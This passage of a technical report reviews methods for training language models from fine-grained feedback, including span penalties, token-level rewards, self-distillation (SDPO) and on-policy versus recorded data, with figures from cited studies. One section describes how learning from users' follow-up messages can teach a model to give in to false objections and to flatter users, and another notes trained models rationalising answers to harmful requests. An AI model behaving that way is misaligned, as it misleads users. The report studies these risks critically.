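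The best pair loss for the revisions was APO-zero, which makes the new version more likely and the old one less likely. APO-down made the model worse. CH-Wang and colleagues found the opposite, probably because a different model wrote their revisions. GPT-4-turbo could write better answers than Llama, so making its revisions more likely was useful. Llama's own rewrites may have been little better than what the model could already produce after SFT. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-down when the preferred answers are worse than the model's own.

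Earlier studies got gains from SFT on rewrites, but under easier conditions. ILF trained a GPT-3 model that had not been instruction-trained, ILF's version for code kept only programs that passed tests, and HelpSteer3's largest gains came from a stronger model's responses. CH-Wang and colleagues started with an instruction-trained model and trained it on only 277 of its own rewrites, without selecting the best ones.

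Starting with an instruction-trained model does not by itself rule out gains. *Text2Grad* used ILF as a baseline for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 5,000 summarisation examples. ILF scored 0.259 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries, compared with 0.195 for plain SFT. ROUGE-L can rise when a model merely learns the right length and style. Still, the small number of rewrites is a likely reason they failed as training targets, and a larger set might have worked.

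### Penalising a marked span as a whole

Developers can also train on the marks without any rewriting. Zhang and colleagues used about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations in which professional translators had marked each error and rated its severity. Their loss for a marked span is

−w log(1 − p_span)

where p_span is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens. The weight w is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. Training raises the probability of correct words before the first error as usual, and ignores correct words after it because the model should no longer reach that point.

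Treating the span as a whole avoids the heavy penalties that unlikelihood puts on tokens the model gives a high probability. For example, "1913" might consist of two tokens, "19" with a probability of 0.99 and "13" with a probability of 0.25. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down each token's raw score when w = 1.

| Token | Penalty on each token | Penalty on the whole span |
|---|---|---|
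| "19" | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| "13" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ordinary loss mainly lowers the probability of "19", which is also the correct start of "1912". The span loss leaves that probability almost unchanged, because the easiest way to make the whole span less likely is to lower the probability of "13".

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on translation models with 602 million parameters. For English–German, it beat both SFT on error-free translations and DPO on pairs built from the same marks, according to two automatic quality measures. For Chinese–English, it was always in the top group.

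The method would probably not work with marks as long as those of CH-Wang and colleagues. A span of 79 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a combined probability of about 0.0002, so the penalty and its gradient are close to zero. A rewriter can still use a highlight of that length to see where to look.

### Marks as rewards

Marks and edits can also provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues note that even a plain edit provides a reward, since the amount a user changes measures how far the draft fell short. Marked spans can provide a reward for each part of a response.

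Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on their workers' marks. One predicts whether part of a sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, one predicts whether a sentence contains a factual error, and one scores the completeness of the whole answer. The first two give +1 for a clean segment and −1 for a faulty one, which PPO receives at the segment's last token. The reward for token t is

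rₜ = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β log( π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) )

where k runs over the reward models, wₖ is a model's weight, and Rₖ counts only where one of its segments ends.

In human judgements of 200 answers, this method beat RLHF from ordinary comparisons 61 times, lost 49 times and tied 90 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead in completeness was more convincing, at 39 wins to 19. Separate rewards also let a developer choose what to emphasise. More weight on relevance made answers shorter but less complete and less factual. Removing the relevance reward made the model copy long stretches of the source.

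The team found a clearer benefit in reducing toxic text, where an automatic scorer replaced human marks. Each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the same scorer judged only the finished text and 0.192 before training. The text was also more fluent than when only the finished text was scored, and almost as fluent as before training.

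Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, derived token rewards from small edits. Claude 2 edited the worse response in each pair of an existing dataset, changing as little as possible. The reward model gives every token a score and averages them, then learns to rate the edited version above the original. If the unchanged words score the same in both, they cancel. For "The Titanic sank in April 1913" and its correction, counting each word as one token, that leaves only

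( r("1912") − r("1913") ) / 6

PPO with these token rewards beat a reference model 51.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary PPO. But PPO on the edited data with only one reward per response still won 51.2% of the time, so nearly all the gain came from better pairs rather than from rewarding individual tokens. The 46.5% comes from an earlier paper, and Claude both made the edits and judged the responses, which may have inflated the difference.

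In *Text2Grad*, GPT-4o critiques each response and then marks the good and bad spans that the critique supports. A reward model learns to do the same, and PPO uses a reward of +1 for every token in a good span, −1 in a bad one and 0 elsewhere. On summaries, ROUGE-L was 0.291, compared with 0.262 for ordinary PPO. On four programming benchmarks, average accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 62.5%.

The marks worked better when they were selective and when GPT-4o explained its judgement first. Marking about 70% of the tokens instead of 30% lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196, because many of the extra marks fell on words that carried little meaning. When GPT-4o marked spans without an explanation first, accuracy on the programming benchmarks fell to 59.2%, below the untrained model's 61.1%. Human feedback on the summaries gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, almost the same as the score from GPT-4o's feedback, which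 cost roughly a tenth of a cent per response.

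## Teaching the model what it would have said after reading the feedback

To turn a critique into marks or rewards, a person or a second model has to decide which words it refers to. Self-distillation gets this information from the model being trained. If a comment such as "The year is wrong. The ship sank in 1912" would have changed the model's answer, a developer can compare the model's predictions with and without the comment, then train it to make the better-informed predictions when it doesn't see the comment.

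Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). It has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt x with a response y.
2. Feedback f comes back from a user, a critic or a program that runs the response.
3. The developer adds the feedback to the prompt and passes the same response through the same model, recording the probabilities of the next token at every position. In this role the model is the teacher.
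4. The developer takes the feedback out again and trains the model, now the student, towards the teacher's predictions.

The third step generates no new text, so it costs much less than a second response. With q for the teacher's distribution, the loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The developer holds q fixed when computing the gradient. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

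Suppose a model that is less reliable on dates has answered "The Titanic sank in April 1913." The table gives invented probabilities before and after the comment goes into its prompt.

| Token | Without feedback (π) | With feedback (q) | log(q/π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "April" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "1913" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| "1912" | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.1 |
| All other years | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.7 |

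The loss is zero at "April" and 1.23 at the year. A gradient step lowers the raw score of "1913" by 0.75, and raises the score of "1912" by 0.70 and the scores of the other years by 0.05 in total. An unlikelihood penalty on "1913" would give the other years a quarter of the total increase, compared with 7% here, because the penalty contains no information about which year is right.

The same comment has the opposite effect in some earlier methods. A feedback-conditional policy given "The year is wrong" is meant to produce an answer with a wrong year. CUT also compares two prompts, but it flags "1913" because the critique makes that year more likely. SDPO's prompt ends by asking the model to solve the original problem correctly, so the comment works as advice. SDPO relies on the model already being able to follow such advice, because the loss doesn't train the teacher to use feedback.

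### SDPO on programming problems

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO mainly on 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. When a program failed, the teacher's prompt included the error message or failed test. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the prompt also included that program. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Results varied by less than a point across three training runs, so chance does not explain the gap.

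Training used a random half of the tests that decided the final score, apparently on the same 131 problems. Both methods had this advantage, so it doesn't favour SDPO over GRPO. But it makes the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without such training, much less informative.

The team also varied what the teacher could read. The table gives accuracy after at most 60 training steps.

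| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's own attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, SDPO scored slightly below GRPO's final 41.2%, though GRPO had trained for 80 steps. SDPO clearly beat GRPO when it combined the messages with successful attempts, and identifying those attempts requires a test of correctness. Adding the student's own attempt worsened the results because it made the teacher more likely to repeat that attempt.

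Some of the benefit comes from scoring each token separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the scores over each response, so that all its tokens got the same weight, as in GRPO, SDPO kept only part of its lead over GRPO. They also tried tasks where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, using successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were about a third as long. GRPO still did better on biology with both models they tried.

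SDPO works less well on weaker models. It was only slightly better than GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model that makes little use of feedback in its prompt is not much better as a teacher than as a student. Mixing 10% of SDPO's signal with 90% of GRPO's helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt stronger models.

An outside comparison was also less favourable to SDPO. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 4,000 mathematics problems. SDPO averaged 38.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. SDPO was a baseline, so the team may not have tuned it as carefully as their own method. The base model also had no instruction training, which probably made it worse at using feedback.

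Training can also become unstable because the teacher shares the student's weights. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. A teacher kept at its initial weights reached 48.8%, and one that used a slowly updated moving average of the student's weights reached 49.3%.

Part of the instability may come from applying the method to answers that are already right. In *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a correct answer is already a good target, so training the model towards different predictions is unnecessary and can contribute to collapse. They use weighted SFT on correct answers and self-distillation on wrong ones. They also limit the update at each token, more tightly where the student is more certain, and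 report more stable training.

A teacher can be useful even when it can't solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding in 64 attempts, and applied SDPO repeatedly to one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The teacher initially failed every time on all nine problems, but it could presumably still use an error message to identify which part of a program to avoid, and those small corrections accumulated. GRPO would learn nothing on such a problem until an attempt succeeded.

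### Learning from what users write next

Users of a chatbot often give feedback without meaning to, by complaining or by asking for a revision. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as the feedback. The teacher's prompt includes this message, labelled as a future message from the user, with an instruction to use it as a guide. If the user asks for a more formal version of an e-mail, words such as "Hey" and "Just" become less likely. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the predictions barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

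The team trained on 14,000 real WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 responses with a follow-up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the student learned from text it hadn't produced. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training. The benchmarks are AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for answer length; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format; and two parts of Arena-Hard v2.

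| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts (mathematics and code) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

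Most of the gains are small, and some could be noise. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, gained most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues think that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. That may explain Qwen3-4B's loss, but not why it also had the largest gain. It may instead have learned a style that AlpacaEval's judge favours without getting better at solving problems.

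The gains don't come from imitating the recorded responses, since SFT on those responses lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The choice of conversations did matter. When a random sample of WildChat replaced the selected conversations, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

### Users who are wrong or want praise

A user's reply shows what the user wants, which may not be what is true. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model reads the replies, the log-ratio for a whole response is

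log( π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where o is the user's follow-up, r is how much that user values the response, and Z is a normalising term. They conclude that the method implicitly maximises the satisfaction of whoever is writing.

Suppose the model correctly answers "1912" and the user objects, "No, it was 1913." If the objection lowers the model's probability for "1912" from 0.90 to 0.45, the log-ratio is −0.7, and training makes the correct answer less likely, even for users who don't object. If the probability stays at 0.90, the log-ratio is zero and training does no harm. The damage therefore depends on how readily the model already defers to users, and an instruction to treat the user's message as a guide probably makes it defer more.

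Satisfied users can also mislead the model. A positive reaction tends to reinforce the words before it, so a user who doesn't notice that "1913" is wrong and thanks the model may strengthen the error. The model learns flattery in the same way. If users respond to criticism of their poems by asking for something more encouraging, the critical words become less likely, and the model reviews later poems more favorably.

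Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test whether a model gives in to false objections. Their benchmarks measure preference, instruction-following, writing and knowledge. The closest evidence comes from simulated users with preferences about style. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's answers beat those of the original model more than 85% of the time. When the team reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Adapting quickly is useful for style, but the loss treats a false belief the same way as a stylistic preference.

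The team acknowledges that SDPO can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt, such as changing a factual answer only if the objection is correct. That would help only where the model knows enough to judge the objection. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports a related finding about models that tutor other models. Feedback from tutors that knew less about the subject was more likely to turn a correct first attempt into a wrong one.

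### Critiques that follow the answer

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that giving the teacher a complete reference solution as feedback can discourage correct answers. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually differ in notation, phrasing and order. In the paper's examples, a teacher with the reference solution in its prompt lowered the probability of nearly every token in a correct answer, only because the answer was worded differently.

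They replaced the reference with a critique that follows the student's answer step by step. To write it, a larger model, QwQ-32B, copied the student's correct steps, replaced the first wrong one and finished the solution in the student's style. With this critique, the teacher raised the probability of the correct steps and sharply lowered the probability of the text around the error.

How much the critique quoted made a large difference. For the Titanic answer, the possibilities would look like this:

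- "You wrote that the Titanic sank in April 1913. The year should be 1912." The prompt now contains the faulty sentence, and the model's tendency to repeat text from its prompt can make "1913" more likely.
- "Everything before the year is correct." The prompt contains none of the correct words, so the teacher may favour another wording and penalise them.
- "The Titanic sank in April 1912." The prompt repeats the correct words and leaves out the error.

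The last form worked best. Kara and Ersoy suspect this is because of induction heads, parts of the network that continue a sequence as it continued earlier in the text. This would also explain why SDPO did worse with the student's own attempt in the teacher's prompt. But a critique in this form is nearly the same as a light edit by a stronger model, so the method depends on a critic that can already solve the problem.

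The student in the experiment was Qwen3-1.7B, which trained on 282 difficult mathematics problems. The table gives results from 12 answers to each of 30 test problems.

| Training | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | Right at least once in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Self-distillation with step-by-step critiques | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

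The 16.1-point lead over GRPO is probably too high. Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint separately for each measure using the same 30 problems, and by the end of training the self-distillation methods led GRPO by only about 8 points. The critic was also far larger than the student and had access to the reference solution, whereas GRPO used only a verdict of right or wrong. The teacher ran in Qwen3's thinking mode and the student did not, so part of the gain may come from the student picking up habits of that mode.

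The 5.3-point lead over reference solutions is a fairer test of the feedback's form because everything else stayed the same, but it is small for a test of only 30 problems.

Song and Zheng's survey describes two more studies in which the form of feedback mattered. In one, advice extracted from critiques worked better than the raw critiques. In the other, adding a failed attempt alongside a successful one in the teacher's prompt raised average accuracy on LiveCodeBench but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

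### Forecasting the gain from the teacher's lead

A developer can measure how much a given kind of feedback helps the teacher before starting any training. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, tested whether this initial lead predicts the student's final improvement. They trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6 with six versions of the teacher's prompt, which ranged from no extra information to a successful attempt with feedback. With accuracies as fractions, the best-fitting line was

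final gain = 1.49 × initial lead − 0.003

and it explained 95% of the variation between prompts. A teacher that starts 10 percentage points ahead of the student predicts a gain of about 14.6 points. The gain can exceed the lead because the teacher improves along with the student. The team also measured the lead and the gain at different sampling temperatures, which affects the slope.

The line was almost the same when they kept one prompt and varied the size of the Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But for Olmo-3-7B the slope was only 0.66, so the same 10-point lead predicts a gain of about 7 points. So a developer would need a few full training runs on a new family of models before forecasting gains in points. Ranking possible prompts by the teacher's lead doesn't require those runs and could save a lot of compute, since each run took about 20 hours.

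The evidence for the law is thin. Judging by its p-value, the Olmo line seems to be based on only three prompts, and the comparison of sizes is based on four models. He et al. left out their runs with a 14-billion-parameter model as inconclusive. They also report that the fit was just as good, to three decimal places, when they predicted each point from the others. Such a test normally gives a worse fit, so this may be a mistake.

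Hübotter and colleagues' results on the same model and benchmark fit the law less well. With a successful attempt in its prompt, the teacher led by about 14.5 points and the student gained 14.7. Adding error messages barely changed the lead but raised the student's gain to 20.4. With error messages alone, the teacher led by 4.6 points and the student gained 12.0. The two studies' settings differed somewhat, but these figures suggest that the lead is more useful for ruling out poor feedback than for choosing between two good kinds. A successful attempt gives the teacher a solution to one problem. An error message may help it identify a mistake that the student makes in many problems, which would improve the student's learning more than the teacher's initial accuracy.

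### Training on the second attempt

Rescoring is limited when the student's whole approach is wrong, because the teacher must continue from the student's own words, and after several bad steps there may be no good next token. An alternative is to train on a second attempt written with the critique in the prompt. ILF does this with SFT, whereas Song and colleagues use a numerical reward.

In their method, the model writes a first answer y, a judge criticises it, and the model writes a second answer y′. Training then changes the probability of y′ given only the original prompt, with the weight

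w = R(x, y′) − b

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the average reward of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a correct second answer gets a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.

The choice of b matters because GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the second answers. If critiques make 95% of second answers right, all eight will be right in 66% of groups. Every weight in those groups would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from them, even though its first answers were still often wrong.

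Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows the accuracy of the trained model's first answers, written without any critique. The last column shows results for their other method, which adds critique prediction to reinforcement learning.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Second attempts | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
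| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains over GRPO were large on puzzles and small on mathematics. Some of the improvement must come from the judge's knowledge, since the judge was far larger than the model being trained. Replacing the critiques with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results.

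Letting the model read critiques during reinforcement learning was not enough by itself to improve its first answers. When Song and colleagues rewarded both answers with GRPO but did not train the model to produce the second answer without the critique, first-answer accuracy on the logic puzzles was 35.2%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO.

Hübotter and colleagues compared rescoring with SFT on correct second attempts. SFT reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, 6.1 points below SDPO, and the model lost slightly more of its other skills. SFT also required twice as many generated answers. But their SFT baseline took its answers from the initial teacher and ignored failures, which made it weaker than Song and colleagues' method, so the result doesn't show whether rescoring is better than a well-designed method that uses second attempts.

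### How far this is reinforcement learning

SDPO's loss looks like ordinary distillation, but its gradient has the same form as a policy gradient. At one position, write π(v) for the student's probability of token v and q(v) for the teacher's. The gradient of the loss is

∇ Σᵥ π(v) log( π(v)/q(v) ) = Σᵥ π(v) log( π(v)/q(v) ) ∇ log π(v) + Σᵥ ∇π(v)

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Reducing the loss therefore moves the parameters in the direction

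E_{v∼π}[ A(v) ∇ log π(v) ], with A(v) = log( q(v)/π(v) )

This is the REINFORCE formula with A(v) in place of the reward. In the Titanic example, A is −2.5 for "1913", +1.1 for "1912" and 0 for "April". GRPO would give every token in the faulty answer the same negative weight. A developer can therefore turn a GRPO program into SDPO by replacing its token weights.

Hübotter and colleagues also show that the loss matches a standard reinforcement learning objective, which maximises a reward while keeping the policy varied. The implied reward for each token v is log q(v). Any loss of the form KL(π ‖ q) can be read this way, whatever q is, so the match is a weaker argument for calling SDPO reinforcement learning than it may appear.

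The main difference is that the model's own predictions determine A, rather than a supplied reward that the model is trained to maximise. A falls to zero as the student's predictions approach the teacher's. If the teacher gives the same wrong answer as the student, learning stops, whereas a reward of zero would still penalise that answer whenever others in its group succeeded.

SDPO also doesn't credit a token for what it leads to later. The loss takes the response as fixed and corrects each prediction separately. A full gradient would include another term for how early tokens change the rest of the response, but Hübotter and colleagues found no measurable benefit from adding it. Song and Zheng describe constructed cases in which omitting the term gives an early decision no credit at all, and others in which moving the student towards a teacher with a higher average reward lowers the student's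 own reward. SDPO therefore has no general guarantee of increasing the reward a developer cares about.

The versions differ in whether they count as reinforcement learning under this report's working definition. Training on recorded WildChat conversations is supervised learning, because the responses are fixed and there is no reward. Song and colleagues' method is reinforcement learning, because it samples new answers and weights them by a reward. SDPO on programming problems is between the two. Its loss has no reward, but it samples new answers at every step, and test results determine which attempts are shown to the teacher as correct solutions.

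## Recorded responses compared with the model's own fresh ones

The methods described so far differ in how they use annotations, and also in who wrote the annotated responses and when. SDPO samples new answers at every step, while ILF and CUT can train on responses collected once. Responses are on-policy if the current model wrote them, and off-policy if they come from a person, another model or an earlier version of the model.

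### Situations the data never covered

During SFT on recorded text, a model learns to predict each word from earlier words that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own words. If every recorded answer says that the Titanic sank in 1912, the model gets no practice at continuing sensibly after writing "1913".

Mistakes can then build on each other. Suppose a model goes wrong at one token in 1,000 and, in the worst case, gets every later token wrong too. An answer of 100 tokens will contain about 5 wrong ones on average, and an answer of 200 tokens about 19. If the model recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Song and Zheng cite the general result from 2011 work on imitation learning that, with an error rate of ε over T steps, the worst-case total error grows in proportion to εT². DAgger, the remedy proposed in that work, asks the expert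 what to do in the situations the learner has actually reached. A critique of a model's own latest answer serves the same purpose.

This argument is weaker for language models than for robots. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question whether practice at recovering from mistakes helps a model that can't take back a word. Such practice is probably more useful for models that reason at length, since they can write "Wait" and correct themselves.

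New feedback on an earlier model's responses doesn't solve the problem. Song and Zheng note that rescoring those responses updates the feedback, but the situations are still the ones the earlier model got into.

### "SFT memorises, RL generalises"

The best-known comparison is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and on a street navigation task. After initial SFT, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute, and tested the model under changed conditions. In the card game, for example, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

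| Change at test time | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Words for directions, scenes as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Words for directions, scenes as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

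The rows on directions count single steps. Reinforcement learning failed in every run on the card game without the initial SFT, because the model's rambling answers gave the checker nothing to score. It also could not restore performance under the changed rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

An advantage like this has two main explanations. The model may benefit from training on its own current responses, or from the reward objective, which favours any response that works rather than one particular text and can make wrong answers less likely. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the sampling and the objective. It also gave the model a checker's message after each failed attempt and let it try again. With ten rounds of checking, reinforcement learning gained 6.0 points under the changed card rules, but with one round it gained only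 0.5.

### Better recorded data

Several replies kept the SFT loss and changed the data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor generalization to training instructions that never varied. They trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. Success fell almost to zero. But when the team still accepted the old words without telling the models, success was nearly as high as in training. The models could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new instructions.

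Using random words for the commands in each training example largely fixed this. Harder puzzles also required worked reasoning in the training data, and with both changes SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the team took that reasoning only from the correct answers of a Qwen3-8B model it had already trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning.

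In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on a teacher model's recorded solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved at both. The table compares the results of eight passes through these solutions with the results of eight passes through two other datasets.

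| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long, checked mathematics solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

All three datasets are off-policy, so training on text the model didn't write doesn't always lead to poor transfer. The benefits depended on the model, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without gaining the skill. Safety also got worse, because the trained models justified answering harmful requests, for instance by reasoning that an answer was "for educational purposes". *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that take images as input, and tries to close the gap between RL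 and SFT by filtering the training data.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

A model can also lose old skills while it learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The SFT targets for mathematics and science came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the SFT models did worse on unrelated benchmarks than the RL models.

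The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, measured only on prompts x from the new task:

E_x[ KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

Fresh sampling tends to keep this distance small. Suppose a model answers the Titanic question correctly 60% of the time, giving a short correct answer 50% of the time and a longer one 10% of the time. Keeping only the correct answers gives the two forms probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no always-correct distribution can be closer to the old one. An annotator who always writes the longer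 form provides equally correct targets, but a model that imitates them perfectly has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

The proof uses KL in the opposite direction from the forgetting formula, although the proof's direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment. The extension from one round of filtering to full reinforcement learning also relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

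To separate the two explanations, the team compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Recorded responses by other models | Fresh responses by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | SFT | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Right and wrong answers | SimPO, a pair loss | GRPO |

At the same accuracy, both methods that used fresh responses caused less forgetting and kept the model closer to its starting point. Penalising wrong answers made little difference. This comparison is the most direct evidence for fresh sampling, since REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. However, it covers only one small model and one task, and the two methods that use wrong answers have different losses.

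Limiting forgetting did not strictly require fresh sampling either. In the image experiment, the model could name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so many labellings were equally correct. The team calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those fixed labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting depended on how far the targets were from the original model's predictions, whichever loss the team used.

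### Why fresh samples can help without new labels

In RLHF, the reward model's judgements of new responses contain no human information beyond the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons should end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, optimisation is perfect, and some further assumptions hold.

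In practice, training on the model's own fresh responses worked better. The team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for both versions. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst. The online version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both versions had less human data. Both versions used the same loss and the same human labels, so those can't explain the gap.

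Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and the online stage then searches only among policies that do well under such a rule. DPO on the recorded pairs has to learn the harder task of writing summaries directly. This is a version of the reward explanation, but it attributes the benefit to learning a judge first, not to the reward-maximising loss.

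If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The team tested two such cases. The online version gained about a point at most with two-word summaries, and nothing when the goal was overlap with a reference summary that the judge did not have. Both results fit, but they have other explanations. Two words leave little room for a model's mistakes to build up, and a judge without the reference may give poor feedback.

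Another of their experiments fits the fresh-sampling explanation just as well. When all the original pairs came from the starting model, new samples from it brought no clear benefit, but after a round of DPO had changed the model, new samples from the changed version did help. Only the judge differed in the first case, which suggests that a learned judge is not enough by itself. The learned judge also ranked the changed version's samples, so the second case doesn't show how much of the benefit came from each.

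### Learning new habits and keeping old skills

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compares student-written and teacher-written responses in self-distillation. The teacher's prompt contained a full reference solution. The study covers 1,200 runs on two models and five tasks. Two of the tasks contradict what the models have learned. One uses base-nine arithmetic without indicating the base, and the other rotates the compass by 90 degrees.

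The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the gain on the new task, and the second is the change on five general benchmarks. Each cell shows the run with the largest gain on the new task. Both self-distillation columns use KL(teacher ‖ student).

| Task | SFT on reference solutions | Teacher's responses | Student's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
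| Tool use | +25 / −3.4 | +28 / −2.3 | +27 / −1.7 |
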